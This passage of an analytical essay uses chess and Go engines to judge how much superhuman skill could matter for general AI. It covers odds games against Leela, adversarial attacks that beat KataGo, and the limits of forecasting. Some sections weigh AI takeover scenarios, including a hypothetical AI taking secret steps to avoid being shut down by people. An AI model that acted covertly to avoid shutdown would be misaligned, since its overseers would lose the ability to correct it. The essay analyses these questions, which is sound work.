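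AlphaGo Zero is evidence about only a few of the conditions on that list. It makes large, sudden innovations look more likely, and perhaps also innovations that work across several tasks, since a similar method later worked for chess. It is not evidence that a project could keep such an innovation secret or that the resulting system would pursue its own plans. A single innovation, if powerful enough, could also make several of Hanson's conditions true at once, which weakens the case for his very low figure.

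Yudkowsky became more confident that events had supported his position over Hanson's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a later discussion where he says that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler architecture than he had argued for and generalised more widely. He thought reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. But he has also written that AI's rapid gains without self-improvement make it more plausible that AI could stay at an interesting level for a while before any foom begins.

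The review is sceptical of both men's claims to have been right. In the text of the debate, it found no clear version of the prediction about simple architectures that Yudkowsky remembered making. On the value of human knowledge, it treats AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and DeepMind's StarCraft program and GPT-4 as evidence for Hanson's. The StarCraft program needed human games to get started, and GPT-4's training used a large share of everything people have written. Overall, the review rates Hanson's predictions slightly higher.

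This is a problem for the whole exchange, because neither man had said in advance how probable his theory made a program like AlphaGo Zero. Each could therefore decide afterwards what his theory had implied. The broader dispute has continued, though it no longer depends much on Go. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco still centres on whether AI will soon start to improve itself rapidly.

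### The same standard for comfort and alarm

People who dismiss chess engines as reassurance because games are too unlike the world can't then treat Go programs as a warning. Their reason for ignoring the first would apply equally to the second. Probability theory adds a related requirement:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*)

The probability of *H* before an observation must equal the average of its possible probabilities afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. So if AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise makes *H* more probable, a slow and expensive rise would have had to make it less probable.

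The exception is when the two inferences use different parts of the evidence. Yudkowsky can cite the speed of AlphaGo Zero's improvement as evidence about how quickly an AI could gain a large advantage in skill. He can also consistently deny that the engines' failure to take over is reassuring, because their lack of drive and reach explains it. Bensinger and colleagues are also consistent, since they use games to argue that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level and make separate claims about the goals such systems would have.

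Yudkowsky's position is harder to defend when he uses Go as evidence, because Go resembles the game he objected to in Sanders's essay. He said chess is too simple and too well understood to show what intelligence is worth. Go also has exact rules and allows unlimited practice, which is a large part of why a program could learn it in three days. His reply that people needed centuries for the same game shows that AI can learn much faster than people do, but not that it could learn medicine or politics in three days, because nobody can play millions of practice games of either.

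The test is just as much a problem for Sanders's essay, which treats AlphaZero as a preview of general AI. If AlphaZero's probable loss without its queen is evidence about general AI, then so is the fact that it defeated the leading chess engine after less than a day of training. Sanders reports this but draws no conclusion from it about how quickly general AI might improve.

Hanson also relies on evidence from narrow systems more than his reply to Yudkowsky suggests. Much of the 70-year record of steady progress in computing consists of programs that do one job. If AlphaGo Zero is too narrow to be evidence about general AI, so is each of those programs. Hanson can fairly answer that he has many cases while Yudkowsky has one, and that he also relies on broader evidence, such as the history of economic growth.

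### Do narrow cases give only a lower bound?

Some critics of the chess comparison think the record of narrow AI gives only a lower bound on what general AI could do.

A general agent that can use a computer can play chess at least as well as Stockfish by running it and copying its moves. The same holds for AlphaFold or any other program the agent can get and has the time and sense to use. But people can run these programs too, so this lower bound on the agent's abilities gives it no advantage over its opponents.

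Without such tools, the bound is not guaranteed. *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, expects general AI to be flawed, especially at things its makers did not build it for, such as conquering the planet. It points out that Bobby Fischer was brilliant at chess despite his wild conspiracy theories. One commenter replied that developers may well train AI in many of the skills conquest would need, including strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations.

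Even Stockfish is not better than people at every part of chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a position where White has extra pieces but no way to use them, because Black can keep moving the king safely. A person can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish scores the position as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the draw that follows fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero does no better. According to a commenter, Stockfish's developers have not prioritized this because such positions are rare and detecting them has not won the engine enough extra games. So the lower bound applies to Stockfish's results over many games, but not to its play in every position.

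*The bullseye framework* treats flaws like this as a reason to doubt that general AI could take over. The Stockfish essay in effect replies that an AI could win a conflict while remaining worse than people at some tasks, just as Stockfish beats everyone despite its mistakes. A lot depends on whether opponents can steer the contest towards the flaws, as they have sometimes done in Go. A reader of Sanders's essay mentions that people have beaten a top Go program in an even game by copying the style of another program, which researchers had trained to defeat the first.

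A narrow case can give an upper bound on a general agent's performance when the task itself sets the limit, as in tic-tac-toe, because that limit applies to every system that keeps to the rules.

A system's failure alone doesn't limit what other systems can do, because a better one might have succeeded. Sanders reports that AlphaZero lost 5 of 600 games against Stockfish when playing as White. White moves first and almost certainly never has to lose, so those losses were AlphaZero's mistakes and set no limit on a stronger player. An engine's loss gives an upper bound only if someone shows that the best possible play would also have lost.

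None of this gives a useful lower bound on the power of general agents. Engines have gained no power, so the lower bound they give is zero.

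## How much does extra skill buy inside a game?

Chess engines have never gained any power because they lack agency, but that doesn't explain why they sometimes fail to win at chess. Games are therefore a fair place to test the claim that skill has diminishing returns, though the result may not hold outside games.

People who talk about diminishing returns in chess may mean either that each further gain in playing strength takes far more computing power than the last, or that a stronger player wins only a few more games. It helps to consider these separately, because an improvement that takes a lot of computing power can still win many more games.

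### From computing power to playing strength

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses data on the ratings and hardware of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. In that time the programs went from novice to far superhuman, and the computing power they used grew about 100 million times. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go.

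Looking further ahead is expensive because the number of possible lines multiplies with every move. If each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking a million. Real engines skip most of these lines, but the number still grows exponentially. As a formula, the relationship for chess is roughly

*R* = 242 · log₁₀ *C* + constant

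where *R* is the rating and *C* the computing power. Each doubling of *C* adds about 73 points, so the second thousand processors add much less than the first thousand did.

In this data, differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings. That probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were also finding better methods during the same decades. Thompson and colleagues mention an estimate that a modern program on a 1994 home computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM's Deep Blue used vastly more hardware when it beat him a few years later. Still, Deep Blue's designers had estimated a gain of about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, so 242 is unlikely to be far off.

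### From playing strength to results

The Elo system turns a rating lead *d* into an expected score *E*, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An extra 242 points can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on how far ahead the player already is.

| Lead before | Expected score | Expected score with 242 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.1% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 92.7% |
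| 400 | 90.9% | 97.6% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.8% |

A player who is already 800 points ahead gains about three quarters of a percentage point in total. Returns diminish because nobody can score more than 100%.

But the formula also implies that *E*/(1 − *E*), the ratio of points won to points lost, equals 10^(*d*/400). An extra 242 rating points therefore multiplies that ratio by about 4, wherever the player starts. The player who was 800 rating points ahead goes from losing about one point in 100 to about one in 400. That change hardly matters if the aim is to win most of a long series of games, but it matters a great deal if a single loss would be a disaster.

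At very large rating gaps, the formula is an extrapolation and shouldn't be trusted much. titotal, with an estimated rating of about 1100, calculates a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish from the normal starting position, but says the real chance is probably lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the code.

### The draw ceiling

Another limit in chess is that a good enough defender can usually draw. If the weaker player draws a share *D* of the games, even a perfect opponent can score no more than 1 − *D*/2. If *D* is 90%, that maximum is 55%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of only 35 points, even if the perfect player understands the game far better.

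Games between top engines mostly end in draws. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72, for a lead of about 100 Elo points (Silver et al., 2017). In *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), Leela Chess Zero played against itself, and when both sides' searches assumed the best replies, they quickly exchanged pieces and reached drawn endgames. Draws also limit an engine's advantage over people. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* estimates that Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, probably from two draws.

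This ceiling comes from the rules of chess and its balanced starting position, so it is no evidence that extra intelligence stops being useful in general. Go has no draws under its usual scoring. Even in chess, extra skill has plenty of room to improve the result if the stronger player starts from a losing position.

### Did superhuman play uncover any secrets?

Sanders argues that superhuman chess engines win mostly by methods people already knew. AlphaZero controls the centre, protects its king and attacks weaknesses as people do, but more consistently. It found no opening that wins by force and no unstoppable attack. Sanders thinks its biggest lessons for human players were to push the h-file pawn a little more often and to worry a little less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent. World championship players have made smaller errors over time, but their play did not suddenly improve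 in the 2000s or 2010s, when engines became much stronger than people.

Go turned out differently. A reader of Sanders's essay pointed out that the best Go programs play openings that people in 2015 considered bad, such as invading a corner very early at the point three lines in from each edge. Human players have since adopted them. The comparison favours Yudkowsky's view over Sanders's, though two games are too few to settle whether richer domains reward skill more.

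Sanders was also looking for secrets in games where both sides start even. The history of odds games shows that there was more for engines to learn about playing from far behind.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023, titotal played against Stockfish 14 at full strength on Lichess, a free chess website, with some of Stockfish's pieces removed. Stockfish had about a second per move. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

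The amateur tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so the amateur began with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and give Stockfish far fewer pieces to set traps with.

When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it started without one rook, Stockfish won about twenty games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about thirty more to win one, a win rate of roughly 2%. A rook is nominally worth nearly as much as two bishops, but it starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

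These samples are small and come from one person who kept getting more practice, but the main result was clear enough. An amateur with an extra queen could easily beat a superhuman engine, despite having no realistic chance in a normal game, and titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance in resources that intelligence cannot overcome.

titotal also quotes the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman on how the value of a handicap depends on who receives it. An extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points to a player of about international master strength, the title below grandmaster. To an average eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50, because both sides will soon lose pieces by accident anyway. So extra material helps only a player who knows how to use it, and titotal's 1100 rating was apparently enough for a queen.

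### Engines trained to play from behind

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, unlike Stockfish's developers, trained their engine to play with missing pieces. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they further trained a Leela network on games in which it started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players. The new network then played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes for each player plus ten seconds a move, and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Komodo Dragon, the engine with the best earlier record against grandmasters at this handicap and speed, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10.

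The queen-odds version improved even more. In March 2025 Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, reviewed its rapid games, in which each player has at least ten minutes. He reported in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025), a computer chess forum thread, that it broke even with players who would have a rating of about 2355 from FIDE, the international chess federation. Almost everyone who plays chess is weaker than that. One participant in the thread, rated 1400, had always assumed an extra queen would be enough to beat God, but had lost every game so far, even with 15 minutes on the clock.

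Later that year, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played three of the programs. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura drew a match in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute, when Leela started without its queen. In blitz, with a few minutes each, he lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. He had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

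Most of the results in slow games come from an event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and wins and draws earned prize money. Leela started most games without a rook, moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one graphics card. In the games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, a performance equivalent to a rating of 2321. With only 31 games, luck could easily have moved that figure by 100 points in either direction. Many of the players were teenagers, who tend to be stronger than their ratings.

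Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent made a serious mistake. People had to play very well to beat it. Everyone who won at the event had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players scored 90% to 92% and still lost.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat another version of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. This version started without its queen, and its opponent without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games. Kaufman therefore gave players an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, but only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, by 20–14. Xiong had lost more games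 than he won on his first day, and he credited his win to earlier practice against the queen-odds version.

### Why the results changed

People have proposed two explanations for why ordinary engines were so much worse at this. One is that an engine trained on normal games has trained on few positions where one side starts without a queen, so it may evaluate them badly. The other is that ordinary engines choose moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply, which makes them poor at exploiting human mistakes.

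Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports clear signs that the ordinary networks were unfamiliar with positions that lacked pieces. They played worse as more pieces were removed. Missing bishops caused the most trouble, because the networks seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weak pawns that the bishops would have protected. A network trained for odds games fixed much of this. But it trained against a humanlike opponent, so it learned about unusual positions and human mistakes at the same time, and its success doesn't show which mattered more.

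An example with invented numbers makes the second explanation easier to see. Suppose an engine is far behind and has two moves available. The quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning whatever the opponent does. The risky move gives it a 1% chance if the opponent finds the one good reply, and a 50% chance otherwise. Against a perfect opponent the quiet move is better. Against somebody who misses the good reply 30% of the time, the risky move wins 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7% of the time, more than three times as often. In general, for its own moves *a* and the opponent's replies *b*, an ordinary engine looks for

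max*ₐ* min*_b* *V*(*a*, *b*)

while an engine that allows for mistakes looks for

max*ₐ* Σ*_b* *p*(*b* | *a*) *V*(*a*, *b*)

where *V* is its chance of winning and *p* is how likely the opponent is to choose each reply.

Joshi built this into Leela's search. For the opponent's moves, the search runs normally for a few simulated lines and then freezes the share given to each reply. If three of the first five lines tried reply A and two tried reply B, the search keeps using 60% A and 40% B, even after further lines show that B is a blunder. The search for Leela's own moves has no such limit, so the simulated opponent stays weak as Leela searches deeper.

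Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against the same opponent, with these win rates:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search that assumes a weaker opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search (middle column), extra computing power stopped helping Leela at 800 positions and eventually made it worse. The deeper it searched, the more it played as an engine would in a normal game, which is the wrong style when a queen down. The right-hand column shows that deeper search still helps when the search is set up for the right opponent.

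This supports part of the objection from missing agency. Critics say that narrow systems lacked a model of the world beyond their task, and here even a very crude model of a fallible opponent more than tripled the win rate. The imagined mistakes came from Leela's own hasty search, not from a model of people. Some of the limits that Sanders and titotal attributed to the game itself arose because the engines lacked information about their opponents.

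Still, fallible opponents explain only part of Leela's success at odds chess. One forum member argued that its habit of avoiding exchanges works well against people but probably not against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that being behind 9 to 8 in material is better than being behind 5 to 4 against any opponent. In the team's tests, the odds versions did far better than normal engines even against programs that had learned from human games. Kaufman expected some advantage against traditional engines too, though a smaller one.

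Leela also still does not take the clock into account. A member of the forum where Kaufman posted found a game in which Leela allowed a draw by repetition when its opponent had no time left. Almost any other move would probably have won. Fixing this would not require a better understanding of chess.

### How much thinking time is worth

Most of Leela's spectacular results came in fast games. In blitz with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, the rook-odds version won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. In the slow games in Jerusalem its rating was 2321, so the extra time was worth about 600 points to its opponents. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that humans usually play about 500 points better in slow chess than in blitz, which suggests that extra time helps them slightly more than usual when the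 opponent keeps setting problems.

Extra thinking time can therefore substitute for extra material. The same report estimates that in slow games Leela is an even match for players rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight. Starting without a rook instead of a knight lowers Leela's level by about 200 points, while giving its opponents time to think properly lowers it by about three times as much. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela performed over 100 points worse after Kaufman added an extra second per move, although its opponents had also had more practice by then.

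### Checking Sanders's prediction

Sanders predicted that a grandmaster rated about 2500 should "reliably crush" an AlphaZero that started without its queen. The estimate puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so losing the queen lowers AlphaZero to about 1500. The grandmaster would then score 99.7%.

Nobody seems to have run this test with AlphaZero, but Leela has the same basic design. In rapid games, the queen-odds version broke even against players rated about 2355, some 850 points above Sanders's figure. A 2500-rated grandmaster would be expected to score about 70% against it. In blitz, it won 93 games and lost 92 against players of roughly international master strength, and it beat one grandmaster 5–0.

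Leela would probably do worse in slow games. If longer thinking time lowers its rating by 600 points at queen odds, as it seems to at rook odds, it would break even with players rated about 1800, and the grandmaster would score about 98% against it. So Sanders was probably right about who would win a serious match at a slow pace. The mistake was to treat a queen as worth a fixed number of points, when its value depends on how fast the players have to move and whether anyone has trained the engine to play without one.

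### Weaker players who beat Go programs

An opponent can also beat a superhuman program without extra pieces. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that loops around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late to save it, though a human amateur can easily see the danger. The attack beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, and it could still win when KataGo simulated ten million lines of play before each move. One of the researchers learned the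 method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. This stopped the original attack, but a new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo simulated 65,536 lines per move (about 64 are enough for superhuman play). The researchers then tried nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The final defender could beat the earlier attackers, but a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it when the defender simulated 512 lines per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The third defence was a different type of neural network,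 which the same kind of attack also beat.

KataGo's developer explained the problem in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work. Ring-shaped groups rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over. KataGo also has to handle an enormous number of possible variations, while an attacker needs to find only one that works.

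A later defence, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), looks more promising. It combines network layers that are good at local patterns with layers that can connect distant parts of the board. In 720 games that started from positions with rings, the attack succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a conventional network. But these games used an existing adversary. Tseng and colleagues had found that defences often stop known attacks but fail against an adversary trained specifically to beat them, so a new adversary might succeed more often than that. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known weaknesses of KataGo.

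As with Leela, knowing the opponent made up for a large disadvantage, but this time the weaker player had the knowledge. The adversary depended on practising against an exact copy of its opponent that never changed. A person who plays a program once, without studying it first, would have to be very lucky to find such a weakness.

People can also win with a head start and no trick. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games against KataGo and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to the South Korean newspaper article *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026, Segye Ilbo). Shin started each game with two stones on the board, which were worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during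 his turns.

Shin won the second game much as titotal beat Stockfish. He chose a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less space for a comeback, and then tried to protect his lead. He finished 4.5 points ahead, so KataGo had won back about three quarters of the head start.

### Positions where extra material is useless

The obvious draws that Stockfish scores as wins are fortresses, positions where the weaker side can keep its opponent out forever, whatever the difference in material. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a puzzle where its author and a friend correctly saw that the position ten moves ahead was a draw. Stockfish changed its evaluation only when they played through its suggested line. In a reply to a comment, the author adds that people can solve some composed problems hundreds of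 moves deep because every move is forced, while an engine struggles to find the solution among all the alternatives.

People can rarely build a fortress against an engine in a normal game, but extra material makes it easier. Pablo Restrepo, a regular on the forum where Kaufman posts, played three blitz games against Leela when it was missing a rook. Each time he closed the position and then mostly moved one piece back and forth until the game was a draw. The longest game lasted 125 moves. He never came close to winning, but a modest advantage in resources can help a lot when someone only needs to avoid losing.

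### The price of a queen

At queen odds, titotal's 90% score implies that Stockfish in 2023 would have evenly matched a player rated about 700. Two years later, Leela evenly matched a player rated about 2355 in rapid games. The difference is around 1,600 points, though the comparison is rough because the time limits and opponents were different. Over a similar period, published estimates of Stockfish's strength in normal chess rose by only about 150 points, from 3549 to 3700.

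This makes the draw ceiling and the levelling-off of the Elo curve much less reassuring. Improvement had almost stopped showing in the results of normal games when engines had hardly begun to win from terrible positions. Anyone who used normal ratings to judge how much more an engine could achieve would have badly underestimated it.

titotal's general claim survives all the same. An engine with only its king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate, and slow games still give people a good chance against an engine without its queen. What changed was the size of the advantage people need, and nobody knows how much further it will go. A new queen-odds network in December 2025 added about 50 points in tests against other programs, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

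The title of that post points to a reason for caution in the other direction: by then, Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games on Lichess. This gave their developers a huge record of human mistakes and many chances to adjust the settings. Leela's results show how well a superhuman player can do from behind after that much preparation, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do at its first attempt, against opponents it knew nothing about.

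## Does skill matter more or less outside games?

Top chess engines mostly draw with each other, so extra skill barely improves their results in normal games. People who expect general AI to be very powerful think the limit on what skill can achieve is much higher in the wider world, if there is one. People who expect less of it think luck and missing knowledge make that limit lower. By late 2026, results in forecasting, persuasion and mathematics made it possible to test both views outside games.

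### Rich domains

In his reply to Sanders under *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Yudkowsky placed chess between two extremes. One was tic-tac-toe, which a child can learn to play perfectly and in which two people can fill the board in at most 362,880 different orders. The other was a war between 21st-century Russia and the whole Earth of the 11th century, which Russia would win with tanks and, if need be, nuclear weapons. He put chess most of the way toward tic-tac-toe.

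The domains at Yudkowsky's far end are rich. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if it has too many irregular strategies for people to search for all the best ones, and if people can't prove from what they know of the rules that any particular outcome is beyond a smarter player's reach. Chess meets the first condition but largely fails the second, since anyone can prove that a lone king never gives checkmate. Tic-tac-toe between two people in a room is richer in this sense than chess as defined by its rules alone, because one player could pay the other to lose.

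Computer security is a real example. The mathematics of encryption suggests that nobody can read a well-encrypted message in a reasonable time. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had many ways to get around encryption, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The agency could plant bugs in computers intercepted in the mail, hide malware in the built-in software of hard drives, tap cables between data centres, and get keys through legal orders.

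However, an equally clever person without the agency's money, staff, submarines and legal powers could have done little of this. Yudkowsky's war also depends on more than cleverness. He notes that both armies belong to the same species, so Russia's advantage would come from accumulated knowledge and factories. One commenter suggested imagining 200 people with 21st-century knowledge and nothing else, who might not conquer the 11th century at all. Perhaps a superhuman AI would eventually build the factories, but we can't infer how quickly from the richness of the world.

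Another commenter argued that AlphaZero found no spectacular shortcuts because chess has none, whereas living cells prove that the real world allows working nanotechnology. Cells do prove that such machines are possible, but evolution produced cells through an enormous number of trials, so their existence doesn't show that anyone could design new machines of this kind mainly by thinking.

How rich a domain seems depends partly on what people don't know about it. If they can't rule out that a cleverer opponent has a winning strategy, they have good reason to be careful, but the strategy may not exist, or may be too hard for any mind to find.

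### How small advantages add up

Gwern's other argument doesn't depend on undiscovered strategies. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of about 2882 for Carlsen, which gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If *p* is the chance of winning each game, and we ignore draws, the chance of winning a five-game match is

*P* = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

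When *p* is 94%, *P* is 99.8%. Smaller advantages grow in the same way but need more games. Someone who wins 52% of contests has a 66% chance of winning most of 101 contests, has a 90% chance of winning most of 1,001, and is almost certain to win most of 10,001.

Advantages can also multiply. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output may be the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. A scientist who is 10% better on each of six such factors would produce about 77% more. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has a third more money after thirty years.

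All of this assumes that the advantage lasts and that a loss doesn't end the series. Rivals copy good methods, and a trading strategy usually earns less as more money follows it. The second assumption matters even more in a conflict. Suppose an AI has to carry out ten secret steps, each with a 94% chance of success, and people will shut it down if they notice any failure. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, even though the same success rate per game would almost guarantee winning a five-game match.

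### Noise and long plans

Barak and Edelman expect AI to beat people at many technical jobs, but they think its advantage will shrink as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models are far better than simple ones a few days ahead, but much further ahead, no model does better than the average for the season. They think predictions about economies, companies and countries behave similarly, because many people interact and small differences grow.

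The mathematics of growing errors makes this more precise. If an initial error *e*₀ doubles every *d* days, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches *E*, the forecast is useful for

*T* = *d* · log₂(*E* / *e*₀)

Suppose *d*, the time an error takes to double, is two days. Halving the initial error then extends the plan by two days, and reducing it a thousandfold extends the plan by only about twenty. Better measurement and more intelligence still help, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the plan, much as it does in chess search.

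Barak and Edelman also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock advises forecasters to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions on which nobody can do better than guessing, and to concentrate on the ones in between, where effort improves the forecast.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. It comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, better than roughly 80% of men. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above, better than about 88%, yet earned only a third as much as these executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to running a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%.

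But an occupation's average score depends on who enters it, and medical schools, unlike company boards, select for exam results. The average is also weak evidence of how much extra ability would help an executive. Suppose boards of large companies choose people who are 3 standard deviations above average in overall aptitude for the job. If test scores have a correlation of *r* with that aptitude, these people will score about 3*r* standard deviations above average, so an average of 0.85 implies an *r* of about 0.28. Other qualities would then matter more, but a higher score would still help.

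The same figures are also slight evidence against Barak and Edelman's view. Executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, those with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6, and those with more scored 0.85. Running a larger company involves longer plans and more people, so on their view the scores should perhaps not have risen so steadily. In a footnote, they say companies might do better with smarter executives than they hire now, but they doubt it because companies already pay enough that they could presumably attract them.

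Another proposed response to unpredictability is to control a system instead of predicting it. A system that magnifies small disturbances should also magnify small, well-chosen pushes, but choosing the pushes requires the same knowledge as making the prediction. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by John von Neumann, a founder of computer science: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Von Neumann was talking about the weather, which nobody has learned to steer in the seventy-odd years since, for lack of that knowledge.

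People have had more success at making environments less chaotic. Gwern's example is a warehouse where robots navigate by lines and barcodes on the floor, so they don't need to be as good as a person at finding their way. Someone with enough authority can therefore reduce the noise that limits their plans, but an AI without that authority would have to get it first.

### Limits of people and limits of tasks

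Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that games are a misleading guide to how far machines can outdo people. They think machines dominate chess mainly because people calculate slowly. Most work doesn't need fast calculation, and where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for that part.

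In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan claims that most tasks aren't like chess. He distinguishes three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess the limit is computational, and a faster machine can overcome it. In writing the limit is intrinsic, presumably because a piece of writing can only get so much better for its readers. In medical research the limit is knowledge, so even a very fast thinker has to wait for somebody to find the facts.

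Other tasks involve irreducible error, which comes from chance and which no amount of skill can remove. Suppose an event has a probability *q*, given everything anyone could know, and a forecaster puts it at *p*. If we score forecasts by the square of their distance from the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the average penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

A better forecaster can reduce only the first term. If *q* is 70%, somebody who says 60% gets an average penalty of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster gets 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting events such as elections. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially those who work in teams and have simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

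The weak point is the phrase "everything anyone could know". Suppose better analysis could sort those 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% probability and the other with 45%. The perfect forecaster's average penalty would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, so part of the original penalty came from ignorance rather than chance. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people can't tell from their own position how random the world is. It adds that AI has surpassed people at predicting protein structures and proving theorems, neither of which depends mainly on speed.

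At some tasks, though, there is known to be very little room for improvement. Gwern mentions a famous route-planning problem, which is to find the shortest tour of 1,904,711 of the world's cities. By 2007 someone had found a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Gwern uses this example to show that good approximations can get around problems that are practically impossible to solve exactly. But it also means that even a far more intelligent planner couldn't shorten that tour by more than 0.0474%.

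### Forecasting: a ceiling or a crossing?

Forecasting tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction directly. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and AI systems. An AI system won the summer 2026 Cup, and according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), no AI had won before.

Doing well in the Cup seems to take persistence as well as judgement. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it had answered that many too, while many of those behind it had answered few. With so many entrants, the winner may also have been lucky.

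Metaculus's other comparison deals with both problems by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative one means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for the bots:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
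| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
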